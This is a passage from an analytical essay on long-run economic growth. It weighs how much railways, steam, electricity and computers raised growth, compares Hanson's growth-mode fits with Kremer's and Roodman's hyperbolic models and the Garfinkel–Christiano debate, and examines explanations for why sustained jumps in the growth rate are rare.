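### What railways and steam added

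Railways saved the United States less than 5% of national output in 1890, by an estimate based on Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had assumed that American growth depended on them. Fogel estimated the extra cost of sending the same goods to the same places by water and wagon that year. He worked this out in detail for farm products, and the 5% figure extends the result to all freight. The United States was then growing about 4% a year, so by this measure it would have reached the same output a little over a year later without railways. Spread over the sixty years since the first lines opened, the saving adds about 0.08 percentage points a year to growth.

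Fogel's method has biases in both directions. Without railways, people would have farmed and built in different places, so the cost of sending the same shipments by other means overstates the loss. But freight savings miss whatever cheap transport made possible in other industries. When Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated the value of railways from farmland prices in 2016, they got 3.2% of national output, slightly more than Fogel's comparable figure. In *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg looked at factories and estimated that losing the railways would have reduced national productivity by roughly a quarter. They argue that many manufacturers were using too little labour and material, and that railways brought large gains by letting them expand. Their estimate would mean that railways added nearly half a percentage point a year to growth, about six times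 Fogel's figure. That is a large contribution, but far smaller than the fortyfold or sixtyfold speed-up that Hanson attributes to industry.

Nick Crafts used a different method, growth accounting, for steam. Suppose steam engines earn a share *s* of all income, and engine capital per worker grows at rate *k*. The engines then add *s* × *k* to the growth of output per worker. If *s* is 2% and *k* is 10% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points. Crafts then added the productivity gains in supplying steam power and transport, weighted by the size of those activities. The table shows his results for Britain, including railways and steamships, from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004).

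| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and its effect on growth peaked about a century later. In 1800 all of Britain's steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower, less than many large ships have today. Even at the peak, when Britain produced about 9% of world output, its use of steam added only about 0.04 percentage points to world growth. Steam also spread to other countries, and it belongs to the industrial transition that Hanson counts. But no single machine seems to account for more than a small part of that transition.

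### Electric motors and computers

The economic benefits of electricity also came slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899. They did not drive half of it until around 1920.

Early adopters of electric power often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could build cheaper single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But tearing down a working factory for this made little sense, so firms waited until their old buildings wore out.

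Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David linked about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors. If manufacturing was a quarter of the American economy, and the American economy was a fifth of the world's, those two and a half points would have raised world growth by about 0.12 points. Electricity is also a poor candidate for a sudden change because the forty-year delay was longer than the roughly 33 years world product took to double before the First World War.

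David was writing because computers seemed to be following the same course. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared a decade later. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that American output per hour grew about one percentage point faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. They attributed about two-thirds of the increase to making and using information technology. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel extended the calculation in 2013 with revised data.

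| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year | Part due to information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The computer boom lasted about nine years before growth fell back to its earlier rate, so it does not count as a sustained increase. It also added little to world growth, at least through the United States, where an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth raises the world rate by about 0.15 points.

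### Steady growth in the United States

Since 1870 Americans have adopted electricity, cars, aircraft, synthetic fertiliser, antibiotics and computers, yet their average income has grown at a nearly constant rate. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones puts that rate at about 2% a year, with 1.8% from 1870 to 1929 and 2.2% from 1929 to 2007. In a 1995 paper, he fitted a steady growth rate to data from 1880 to 1929 and used it to project average income in 1987. The projection was off by only about 5%, despite a depression, a world war and half a century of new technology.

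Growth was less even over shorter periods, and since 2007 it has been only a little over 1% a year. But none of these inventions permanently raised the country's growth rate. Growth in total output did not rise permanently either. It was faster in the late nineteenth century, when the population was growing quickly, than it is now.

Hanson makes a similar observation about the world as a whole. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that between 1950 and 2003 "no particular technology left much of a fingerprint on the data". This is true, but small effects are hard to detect in world output. An extra 0.15 percentage points of growth a year for nine years leaves world product 1.4% higher, which is less than the difference between a good year and a bad one. The data therefore rule out an invention that doubled world growth, but not one that added a tenth of a point.

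### Whether these inventions kept growth from slowing

Inventions that did not raise the growth rate may still have kept it from falling. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* describes how a single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. An economy can still grow steadily if new technologies take off as older ones level out. Electricity may therefore have been very important even though growth was no faster after it than before, because it took over when steam had little room left to improve.

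A straight line on Jones's graph is consistent with inventions having made no difference, but also with their having produced most of modern wealth by keeping growth from slowing. Income growing 2% a year for 150 years rises almost twentyfold. If growth had started at 2% but halved every thirty years for lack of new inventions, income would have risen only 2.3-fold.

The number of researchers is one piece of evidence that something was pulling growth down. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander, repeated by The Roots of Progress, American growth would now be 50% a year if it had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930. Jones had already estimated that about 80% of American growth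 in income per person between 1950 and 1993 came from longer schooling and a rising share of people working in research, neither of which can rise forever. So growth probably would have slowed if everything else had stayed the same. But these results don't show that the famous inventions prevented a slowdown, because thousands of minor improvements by the extra researchers could have done so.

The gaps between major inventions provide a more direct test of whether new technologies hold growth up. If they do, growth should slow when one technology is exhausted and recover when the next one spreads. American productivity growth did slow after 1973, recover with computers in 1995 and slow again after 2004. Information technology explains only about half of the recovery, though. If computers had merely been replacing older sources of growth, the "everything else" column in the table should have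 fallen as they spread, but it doubled between 1995 and 2004. Some of that increase may be a delayed effect of computers, as firms reorganised around them, which growth accounting would not attribute to the machines. Settling the question would take several such cycles, and there are good data for only one or two.

Countries that adopted the same inventions at different times provide more cases. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compared the adoption of 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity and computers, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. Those income differences are very large, so the inventions together must have had a substantial effect. A more precise test would compare similar regions that got electricity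 decades apart because of geography or politics, and check whether growth in the later ones faded until they got it. This would still reveal little about the richest countries, because none of them went without electricity long enough to show how they would have grown without it.

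## Three separate jumps or one continuous acceleration

Hanson describes economic history as a series of steady growth modes. An alternative is that growth has accelerated continuously, in which case farming and industry would be only names for parts of a single curve.

Separate jumps and continuous acceleration are easiest to tell apart on a graph of the growth rate against the size of the economy, both on logarithmic scales. Separate growth modes should produce a staircase, flat while a mode lasts and steep at each transition, whereas continuous acceleration should produce points scattered around one rising line. Hanson drew this graph and saw a rough staircase, but the points are noisy because small errors in population figures become large errors in growth rates.

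### Hanson's three fits

Hanson fitted three kinds of curve to his 54 figures for world product.

| Curve | Constants to fit | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 8 | 1.8% |
| Three exponentials with adjustable transitions | 8 | 1.7% |
| Hyperbola | 2 or 3 | 10% |

He prefers the second curve, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the old part of the economy and y is the new part. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, and the new part's weight is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ).

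Hanson's value for farming is 2.4, which gives a new part half the size of the old one only 16% of the weight, and one twice the size 84%. Nearly all the change in growth therefore happens around the time when farming overtakes foraging. His value for industry is 0.094, which spreads the change out much more. A new part a hundredth the size of the old one already gets 39% of the weight, and one a hundred times the size gets only 61%. Hanson reads a low value as a sign that the two parts helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farm tools.

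When a is 0.094, growth takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the farming rate and the final industrial rate of 11%. Under plain addition, where a is 1, this would take 40 years. The 430-year transition still counts as sudden by Hanson's test, because it is shorter than half of farming's doubling time. But the fitted growth rate rises from about 1.1% a year in 1800 to 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000, so growth accelerates continuously over the whole period with good data. The fit also implies growth of 5.7% in 2026, about twice the recent rate, so the slowdown since 1973 is a problem for Hanson's preferred model as well as for the hyperbola.

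Hanson also checked what his two exponential models would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The three-term model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years he got from the full data.

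The model with the 58-year mode, the one Hanson could not interpret, gave the better forecast. Coming within 5% over a century is impressive, but it is a single test, and the data include DeLong's allowance for new goods. If that allowance is spread evenly over two centuries, removing it reduces the growth in world product during the twentieth century to about 18-fold. Removing it would also have changed both predictions.

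The hyperbola looks much worse than its rivals, and it reaches infinity in 2004, four years after the data end. But it has far fewer constants to adjust, and fitting one smooth curve to two million years is a harsh test of the idea behind it. If growth depends on size, a plague that kills a third of the population also delays later growth. A fixed curve can't follow such delays, so a fair test has to let shocks affect the path of growth after them.

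### More people, more ideas

The hyperbolic reading goes back to Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published an article in *Science* in 1960 called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Roodman explains their reasoning. Two populations that each grow 1% a year also grow 1% a year when counted together, so exponential growth needs no contact between people. But real people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. How fast they multiply should therefore depend on how many of them there are. The simplest equation for this is

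g = s × yᴮ,

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how much size matters. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population ten times as large grows ten times as fast. With any B above 0, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, so a population growing 2% a year with a B of 1 would have 50 years left.

Von Foerster's team fitted the curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and arrived at the date in their title, Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen below 1%.

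Kremer gave the equation an economic basis in 1993. Suppose output is A × P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/P^(1/3). In a Malthusian economy, output per person stays at subsistence, so population rises with the cube of A. Doubling A supports eight times as many people.

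Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population grows three times as fast as technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, so B is 1. Kremer fitted the model to population estimates covering the million years up to 1960 and got a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

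The result depends on whether ideas become harder to find. If the yearly addition to technology is proportional to P × Aᶜ, then B = 1 − (1 − c)/3. In the case just described, c is 1. When c is 0, B falls to two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. When c is −2, B is 0 and growth is only exponential.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Rising seas cut the Americas and Australia off from the Old World at the end of the Ice Age. The Old World had the most land and presumably the most people to begin with. By 1500 it was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas and then Australia, as we would expect if more people have more ideas. But there are very few such regions, and differences in the plants and animals available to domesticate might also explain the ranking.

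### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman added chance to the equation. In his model, growth at each moment is s × yᴮ, plus a constant that allows for decay, plus a random shock. A positive shock leaves the economy larger, which makes it grow faster afterward. The model solves the problem with Hanson's hyperbola and also one with Kremer's method, which ignored how shocks in one decade affect growth in the next. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, Kremer's method produced estimates of B that varied almost three times as widely as Roodman's.

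His preferred version uses world product since 10,000 BC and gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. The estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether he starts in 10,000 BC or a million years earlier and how many recent figures he includes. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by smaller factors, gives estimates between 0.49 and 0.62.

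Roodman's estimate of B is far enough above zero to rule out a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BC, but Hanson never proposed one. The dispute is over whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps, and Roodman's test only compared acceleration with constant growth.

The model matches the overall shape of history well, partly because Roodman fitted it to the same data. When he simulates many histories from 10,000 BC, actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But the simulated histories differ widely from each other. Of the twenty he shows in an account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, one takes off before 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000.

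A harder test is to fit the model only to the figures before a given date, simulate what should come next and see where the real figure falls among the simulations. Roodman did this for 14 dates. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, with no pattern from one date to the next. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the dates were independent, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would appear in a series of 14 only about 1% of the time.

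Growth in the nineteenth century therefore rose faster than the size of the economy would predict, and later it stopped rising. When Roodman fitted the model to all the data at once, the observed figures fell steadily lower within their predicted ranges from 1960 onwards. The median simulated path from 2019 reaches infinity in 2047, which by the formula above implies that growth in 2019 should already have been about 6.5% a year. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7% a year, enough to double world product. A smooth curve fitted to a path that climbs steeply and then levels off gives predictions that are first too low and then too high.

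The model's fit is worst for income per person. It gives a B of 1.7 for the world average, because income was nearly flat for a long time and then rose abruptly. With that value, the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC. The better fit for world product comes largely from population, which grew more gradually.

### The evidence before 1500

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made the most detailed criticism of the hyperbolic reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examines whether growth was already speeding up before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The earlier period is the one that matters for Kremer's theory, because every theory has growth rising in the industrial period. Garfinkel finds almost no support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400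 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The slope of Hanson's graph can be checked by comparing pairs of periods. In the table, the first two rows use Kremer's population figures and the rest use Maddison's figures for world product. The last column gives the value of B that would produce the observed change in growth.

| Earlier period | Later period | Increase in size | Change in growth rate | Implied B |
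|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 3000–2000 BC | 4.3 times | 15 times | 1.8 |
| 3000–2000 BC | AD 1000–1500 | 17 times | 1.4 times | 0.1 |
| 1000–1500 | 1500–1820 | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | 0.9 |
| 1500–1820 | 1870–1913 | 4.1 times | 6.6 times | 1.3 |
| 1870–1913 | 1950–1973 | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 0.5 |
| 1950–1973 | 1973–2001 | 2.6 times | 0.6 times | −0.5 |

B clearly varies between rows, whereas a single hyperbola would keep it roughly constant. The second row is the strongest evidence for growth modes. Between the third millennium BC and the late Middle Ages, the population became 17 times as large, but its growth rate rose only slightly. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate should have become nearly five times as high.

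But the first two rows use the least reliable figures. The first depends on the disputed population of 5000 BC. The second depends on the population nearly doubling between 3000 and 2000 BC, as it does in Kremer's figures. If it grew by only about a fifth, the implied B would be 0.55.

A modest error in one population estimate can even turn an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. In Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, then every 1,130 years until 1500, so growth sped up. If the population in AD 1 was actually 50% larger, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed down. That 50% error is well within the margin of plus or minus 75% that Roodman uses for that date.

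Garfinkel ran his own regression on population up to 1700 and got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth and almost reaches Roodman's estimate, but it is far from Kremer's. He gives the result little weight because the data are so poor. Radiocarbon studies of early farming regions seem to him at least weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, since many show a burst of growth around the time farming intensified.

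Garfinkel also doubts the mechanism. He thinks Kremer's model gives innovation too large a role in premodern growth, much of which came from clearing land and moving crops to new places. He also finds that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters is set using recent data. This could happen through the parameter c. The work of Bloom and colleagues on American research since 1930 implies a c of about −2.1 by Roodman's conversion. That value makes B slightly negative in the version of Kremer's model above, so growth no longer accelerates.

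Roodman's own model is less sensitive, because output is reinvested in capital and skills as well as in people and ideas. In a worked example, the model remains unstable unless his measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find falls below −9, and he puts the recent American value at about −3. Both numbers are little evidence about ancient farming economies, which had no research laboratories.

### The replies

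Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to size, or B = 1. But growth accelerates with any B above 0, and Roodman's estimate is only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 is the more important question. He explained that he had started with B = 1 and only partly switched to B > 0 because he could hope to distinguish only the two most different cases, 0 and 1, in the radiocarbon data.

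Given this concession, the data before 1700 are strong evidence against Kremer's original version, in which growth rises in proportion to population, but they can't show whether growth was constant or slowly accelerating.

Roodman's second complaint was that saying one model fits better means little without specifying how its errors should behave, because any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. In a good model the errors should look random, and a long run of them in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman's paper includes a test for this, which Hanson's lacks, and Roodman's own model partly fails it. He accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and said he had started with the smooth model because adding randomness to a simple equation was already difficult.

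Roodman also finds Hanson's model hard to believe as a description of causes. The model is a sum of exponentials, so every part of the economy exists from the start and grows at its own fixed rate. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny industrial sector was already growing two million years ago, among the first humans. Roodman knew of no simple equation in which growth depends on the present state of the economy and still comes in episodes. Garfinkel pointed to two-sector models such as Hansen and Prescott's, but that model also has to assume that the modern technology was improving before anyone used it.

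Paul Christiano, an artificial intelligence researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. He provisionally accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he pointed out that discarding them removes evidence on both sides, including the slow growth of those centuries, which is one of the main arguments against acceleration. The remaining data show a large rise in growth over the very long run and another after 1500, and he thought both looked continuous. A model with several separate growth rates also has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

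The rows after 1500 in the table support him up to a point. Growth rose from each period to the next until the 1970s, and it never levelled off as it should within a growth mode. Garfinkel answered that a transition would look gradual in world totals anyway, because countries industrialised at different times, and that American crops had raised growth after 1500 independently of industry. Both points are fair, so the two readings predict nearly the same thing for the period with the best data.

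How much the early data matter depends on when one expects growth to speed up. Someone who thinks a speed-up is equally likely in any year should give most weight to the 11,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1500, while someone who thinks it is equally likely in each doubling of the economy should look mainly at recent centuries. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. Christiano's preference for counting doublings explains much of his disagreement with Garfinkel, whose regressions weight periods by their length in years.

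Garfinkel favours a distinct change mainly for historical reasons. He thinks industrial economies differ from farming ones in too many ways for population to be the main explanation, including their use of fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organised research. Countries with similar starting points can also grow at very different rates, as North and South Korea have, so barriers other than population size must matter. And the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had perhaps thirty times as many people.

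Christiano thought a long list of differences was an argument for gradual change. If many separate factors affect growth, their combined effect will be smooth unless something makes them all change at once. He found a jump at the start of farming easier to believe. Farmed food could increase steadily from almost nothing while wild food stayed roughly constant, and total growth would rise once farmed food became large relative to wild food. Garfinkel replied that the changes around the Industrial Revolution did happen within a few centuries of each other, whether or not anyone can explain why. He added that historians have proposed causal links between them, as in Allen's account of trade, wages and coal.

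Roodman answered part of the objection by pointing out that economists use "technology" for anything that raises output from given resources, including laws and customs. Larger populations may try out more of those too. This makes the model harder to refute, but it doesn't explain why China fell behind. Random shocks could, because growth as noisy as in Roodman's model doesn't have to take off where most people live. But the model then explains little about the event that historians most want explained.

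### Fitting exponentials to a smooth process

While discussing the radiocarbon studies, Christiano said he had generated random growth paths from models in which the underlying process never changes, and compared them with the regional data. The real curves looked to him like ordinary outcomes of such models. Two unrelated exponentials joined together fit the simulated paths well, even though he knew the process had no break. The same experiment could be applied to Hanson's fits.

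A hyperbola exactly equals a weighted sum of infinitely many exponentials, one for every possible growth rate, so a few exponentials with well-spaced rates can follow it fairly closely. Hanson's 58-year mode may be a result of fitting exponentials to hyperbolic growth.

A proper version of the test would generate thousands of random histories from Roodman's model, take world product at Hanson's 54 dates and fit three exponentials to each history. If an average error of 1.7% were common, Hanson's good fit would not be evidence of separate modes. The reverse test would simulate histories with two real jumps and fit Roodman's model to them. If this regularly gave a B near 0.55, his estimate would not be evidence of continuous acceleration. The reverse test matters just as much, because a continuous model can show acceleration even when growth rose in separate jumps.

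It is risky to rely too heavily on a smooth curve fitted to the historical data. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017), Ron Nielsen of Griffith University calls these data exceptionally simple. He argues that population and output grew hyperbolically, with no separate stages, and that the Industrial Revolution did not change their path. But his main economic source, Maddison, gives world product for only six dates between AD 1 and 1820, and the earliest figures are little better than guesses. A smooth curve will pass near most sets of six points that rise faster and faster.

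A graph's scale can also hide a break. Open Philanthropy's graph puts both output and the years remaining until 2047 on logarithmic scales, which shrinks the agricultural and industrial revolutions to what Roodman calls gentle ripples. Yet his own tests put 1820, 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, so a deviation that looks small on the graph can still be too large for the model to explain by chance.

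### How the count changes

The number of increases depends on which reading is right.

| Reading | Increases since 10,000 BC | Earlier increases |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's three modes | Two, farming and industry | One, the first humans |
| Hanson's four-term sum, taken literally | Three, with two of them after 1700 | One, the first humans |
| Continuous acceleration with random shocks | None | Perhaps one, with language |
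| Irregular growth, then a distinct change with industry | One, or two if farming also counts | Unknown |
| A jump with farming, then continuous acceleration | One | Unknown |

If growth accelerated continuously, there were no three separate jumps. The rises of farming and industry would be periods when random variation pushed growth up faster than usual, which historians later marked off as separate eras. The continuous reading may not cover all of human history, though, because Roodman allows that language may have been an earlier break.

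Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* suggests that perfect data might show a mixture of the two, with continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others. In threshold models such as Galor and Weil's, a continuous cause has an abrupt effect, so the same history could be described either way.

The case for a distinct change is strongest for industry, because even Roodman finds that nineteenth-century growth was too fast for his smooth model. But that change took centuries and may have begun as early as 1500. The case for farming depends mostly on a few population figures between 5000 and 2000 BC. None of these fits supports the first increase, since Hanson's human series begins with it and Roodman's preferred series begins long afterwards. It is therefore easier to defend two increases than three, though even two requires trusting the ancient figures more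 than Garfinkel or Christiano does.

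## Why so few innovations have changed the growth rate

Many inventions have made people richer, but world economic growth has had only two or three sudden, sustained increases. Economists have proposed several explanations for why these increases are so rare, and these explanations lead to different expectations about the next one.

### Small shares of a large economy

Most inventions improve only a small part of what an economy produces, which limits their effect on total output. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when one group of producers becomes 1% more efficient, total output rises by 1% times that group's sales as a share of total output. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that this holds for supply chains of any complexity, as long as the change is small and no producer can alter market prices.

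Suppose a sector that makes up 5% of the economy improves by 35% a year, a little slower than computing power per dollar has grown. It adds 0.05 × 35, or 1.75 percentage points, to growth for as long as it keeps its 5% share. That would lift world growth from about 3% a year to almost 5%, a large boost but far smaller than the effect of farming or industry.

Many inventions improve something only once. If someone halves the cost of an input that accounts for 10% of all spending, output rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. If firms take ten years to adopt the change, growth is 0.7 percentage points a year higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate.

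A sector that keeps improving fast seldom keeps its share of spending. When computers get cheaper, people buy more of them, but they still need housing and nursing, which cheap computers do little to replace, so spending shifts towards whatever has not become cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. It also quotes Charles Jones, who writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

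How fast the share shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift towards a good when its relative price falls by 1%. The table shows the same 5% sector improving 35% a year while the rest of the economy does not improve.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share after 10 years | Added growth, points a year | Share after 20 years | Added growth, points a year |
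|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.75 | 5% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 51% | 18 | 96% | 33 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise by only about 11% even if the sector's products became free. At an elasticity of 2, the sector comes to dominate the economy within 20 years and raises the overall growth rate.

The formula that Hanson fitted to past growth has the same property, because a new, faster-growing part of the economy can come to dominate the total only if the exponent *a* is above zero. If *a* had been negative, the slower part would have continued to determine the overall growth rate. His estimate of *a* for industry, 0.094, is only slightly above zero.

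Hulten's theorem can understate the effects of a change. It leaves out most of the gains from new suppliers, which Baqaee and his colleagues think could account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. It also leaves out the investment that follows the change. In a model of an American trade war, consumption falls by 2.6% if investment can adjust and by 0.6% if it can't. If investment amplified the 7% gain from the cheaper input by the same proportion, the gain would be about 30%, which is large but would still happen only once.

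Large changes in the supply of an input also alter its share of output. Oil sales rose from 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after several cuts in supply, so a disruption of the same size did four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. When an essential input becomes abundant, its share falls, and further improvements matter less.

If the main obstacle is that most innovations affect only a small share of the economy, the next increase has to come from something that improves most of the economy at once or can replace most of it. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson rules out farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction because each is a small percentage of a rich economy. He thinks even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of American output.

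Farming fits this explanation well, because food must have been most of what foragers produced. Industry fits less well, because cotton and steam were small parts of the British economy, and growth rose because many sectors improved over the same few generations. Their small shares of the economy explain why no single machine was enough to raise growth, but not why so many improvements happened in the same period.

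### Fast growth that runs out of room

Some part of the economy is always growing much faster than the whole. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows 35% a year would be as large as the entire economy in about 26 years if the economy kept growing 3% a year. Before then, either the industry has to slow down or the economy has to speed up. The industry nearly always slows down, because it depends on the rest of the economy for customers, workers and materials.

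The Foundation for American Innovation illustrates this with a pizzeria that spends its revenue on making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and what the pizzeria has learned doesn't help much in making them.

Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 to build computer tools and use them to build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argues, in his published debate with Yudkowsky, that a tool needs thousands of small insights to be effective, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly a group's output feeds back into its own ability to improve, and thinks this is why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't.

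Hanson thinks a fast-growing process very rarely changes the economy so thoroughly that all of it starts growing at the new pace. This describes jumps more than it explains them, because it gives no way to predict which process will be the exception. It does imply some warning, since the new sector should already be growing at the future rate while it is small. A sector that starts at 0.1% of the economy needs about ten doublings to match the rest, which takes 150 years if it doubles every 15 years. But under Hanson's preferred fit, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next growth mode, so ten doublings would take three to five months.

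### Thresholds of size, density or knowledge

Hanson, like Galor and Weil, thinks faster growth may be possible only after the economy crosses a threshold. He suggests that farming required people to know enough about plants and animals to live off those near one place, and that industry required an economy large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

The threshold need not be sharp if larger economies make more attempts at finding a new growth mode. Suppose each unit of output has the same small chance of producing the breakthrough. An exponentially growing economy produces half of its total output to date during its latest doubling, so most of the chances are recent. The breakthrough therefore tends to come when the economy reaches a roughly predictable size. The middle 80% of outcomes cover a 22-fold range of sizes, or about four and a half doublings, which would take about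 4,000 years at the farming era's growth rate and 110 years at today's.

The data are compatible with this, but they are a weak test of it. Foraging and farming lasted for similar numbers of doublings, and when Hanson applied those numbers to industry, he got 1976 and 1996 as dates for the next transition. World product has more than doubled since 1996 without another transition. But a delay of one or two doublings is well within the expected range, so the missed dates are evidence against a fixed number of doublings between transitions but hardly any evidence against the general idea.

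Total population can't be the threshold, since New Guinea took up farming independently with far fewer people than the Old World had, and Britain industrialised before China. Density or accumulated knowledge is more plausible, but nobody has measured either well enough to predict the threshold. If the only evidence that a society crossed it is that its growth rose, the explanation is circular.

An economy that crosses a threshold may also fall back. Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model an economy that moves between phases as population, technology and social infrastructure affect one another, and that can collapse as well as advance. This would help explain the golden ages that faded, and it means a future jump could also begin and then fail.

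### Several hard steps

Farming or industry might be rare because several unlikely things all had to happen first. The standard model of this kind comes from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who used it in 1983 to explain why intelligent life might be rare. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson co-wrote, calls a step hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within a time T is roughly

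(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) × Tⁿ / n!,

where each λ is the chance of completing one step per unit of time. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 64. Success therefore tends to come late: if it comes at all, there is a 74% chance that it comes in the last fifth of the period. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter argues that five or six steps fit the history of life on Earth.

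Naudé (2026) applies the model to industry in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* and counts at least six hard steps: a large enough population, enough knowledge and skill, a fall in birth rates, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to production, and affordable energy such as coal.

The count comes from Naudé's reading of the literature, and another reader could easily get a different one. That reader might count property rights and finance, which Naudé groups under institutions, as two steps, and population and knowledge as one, since in the theory he relies on, more people produce more ideas. The fall in birth rates is an odd inclusion, because he dates the last step to about 1700 and British fertility did not fall decisively until the 1870s.

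Naudé's data don't support six steps either. He fits a power law to estimates of world product between AD 1 and 1700, treats the exponent as the number of steps, and gets 0.6. He assumes six is right anyway and reconstructs world product by joining the figures for AD 1 and 1700 with a sixth-power curve, but a curve with any other positive exponent could join them too.

The method has two problems that better data would not fix. First, in Carter's model, the chance of finishing by a certain time is proportional to Tⁿ, and there is no reason for world product to follow the same curve. Second, the exponent depends on the starting date. In Naudé's data, world product roughly triples between 1000 and 1700, which implies an exponent of about 2 if we count years from AD 1 and about 18 if we count from 10,000 BC.

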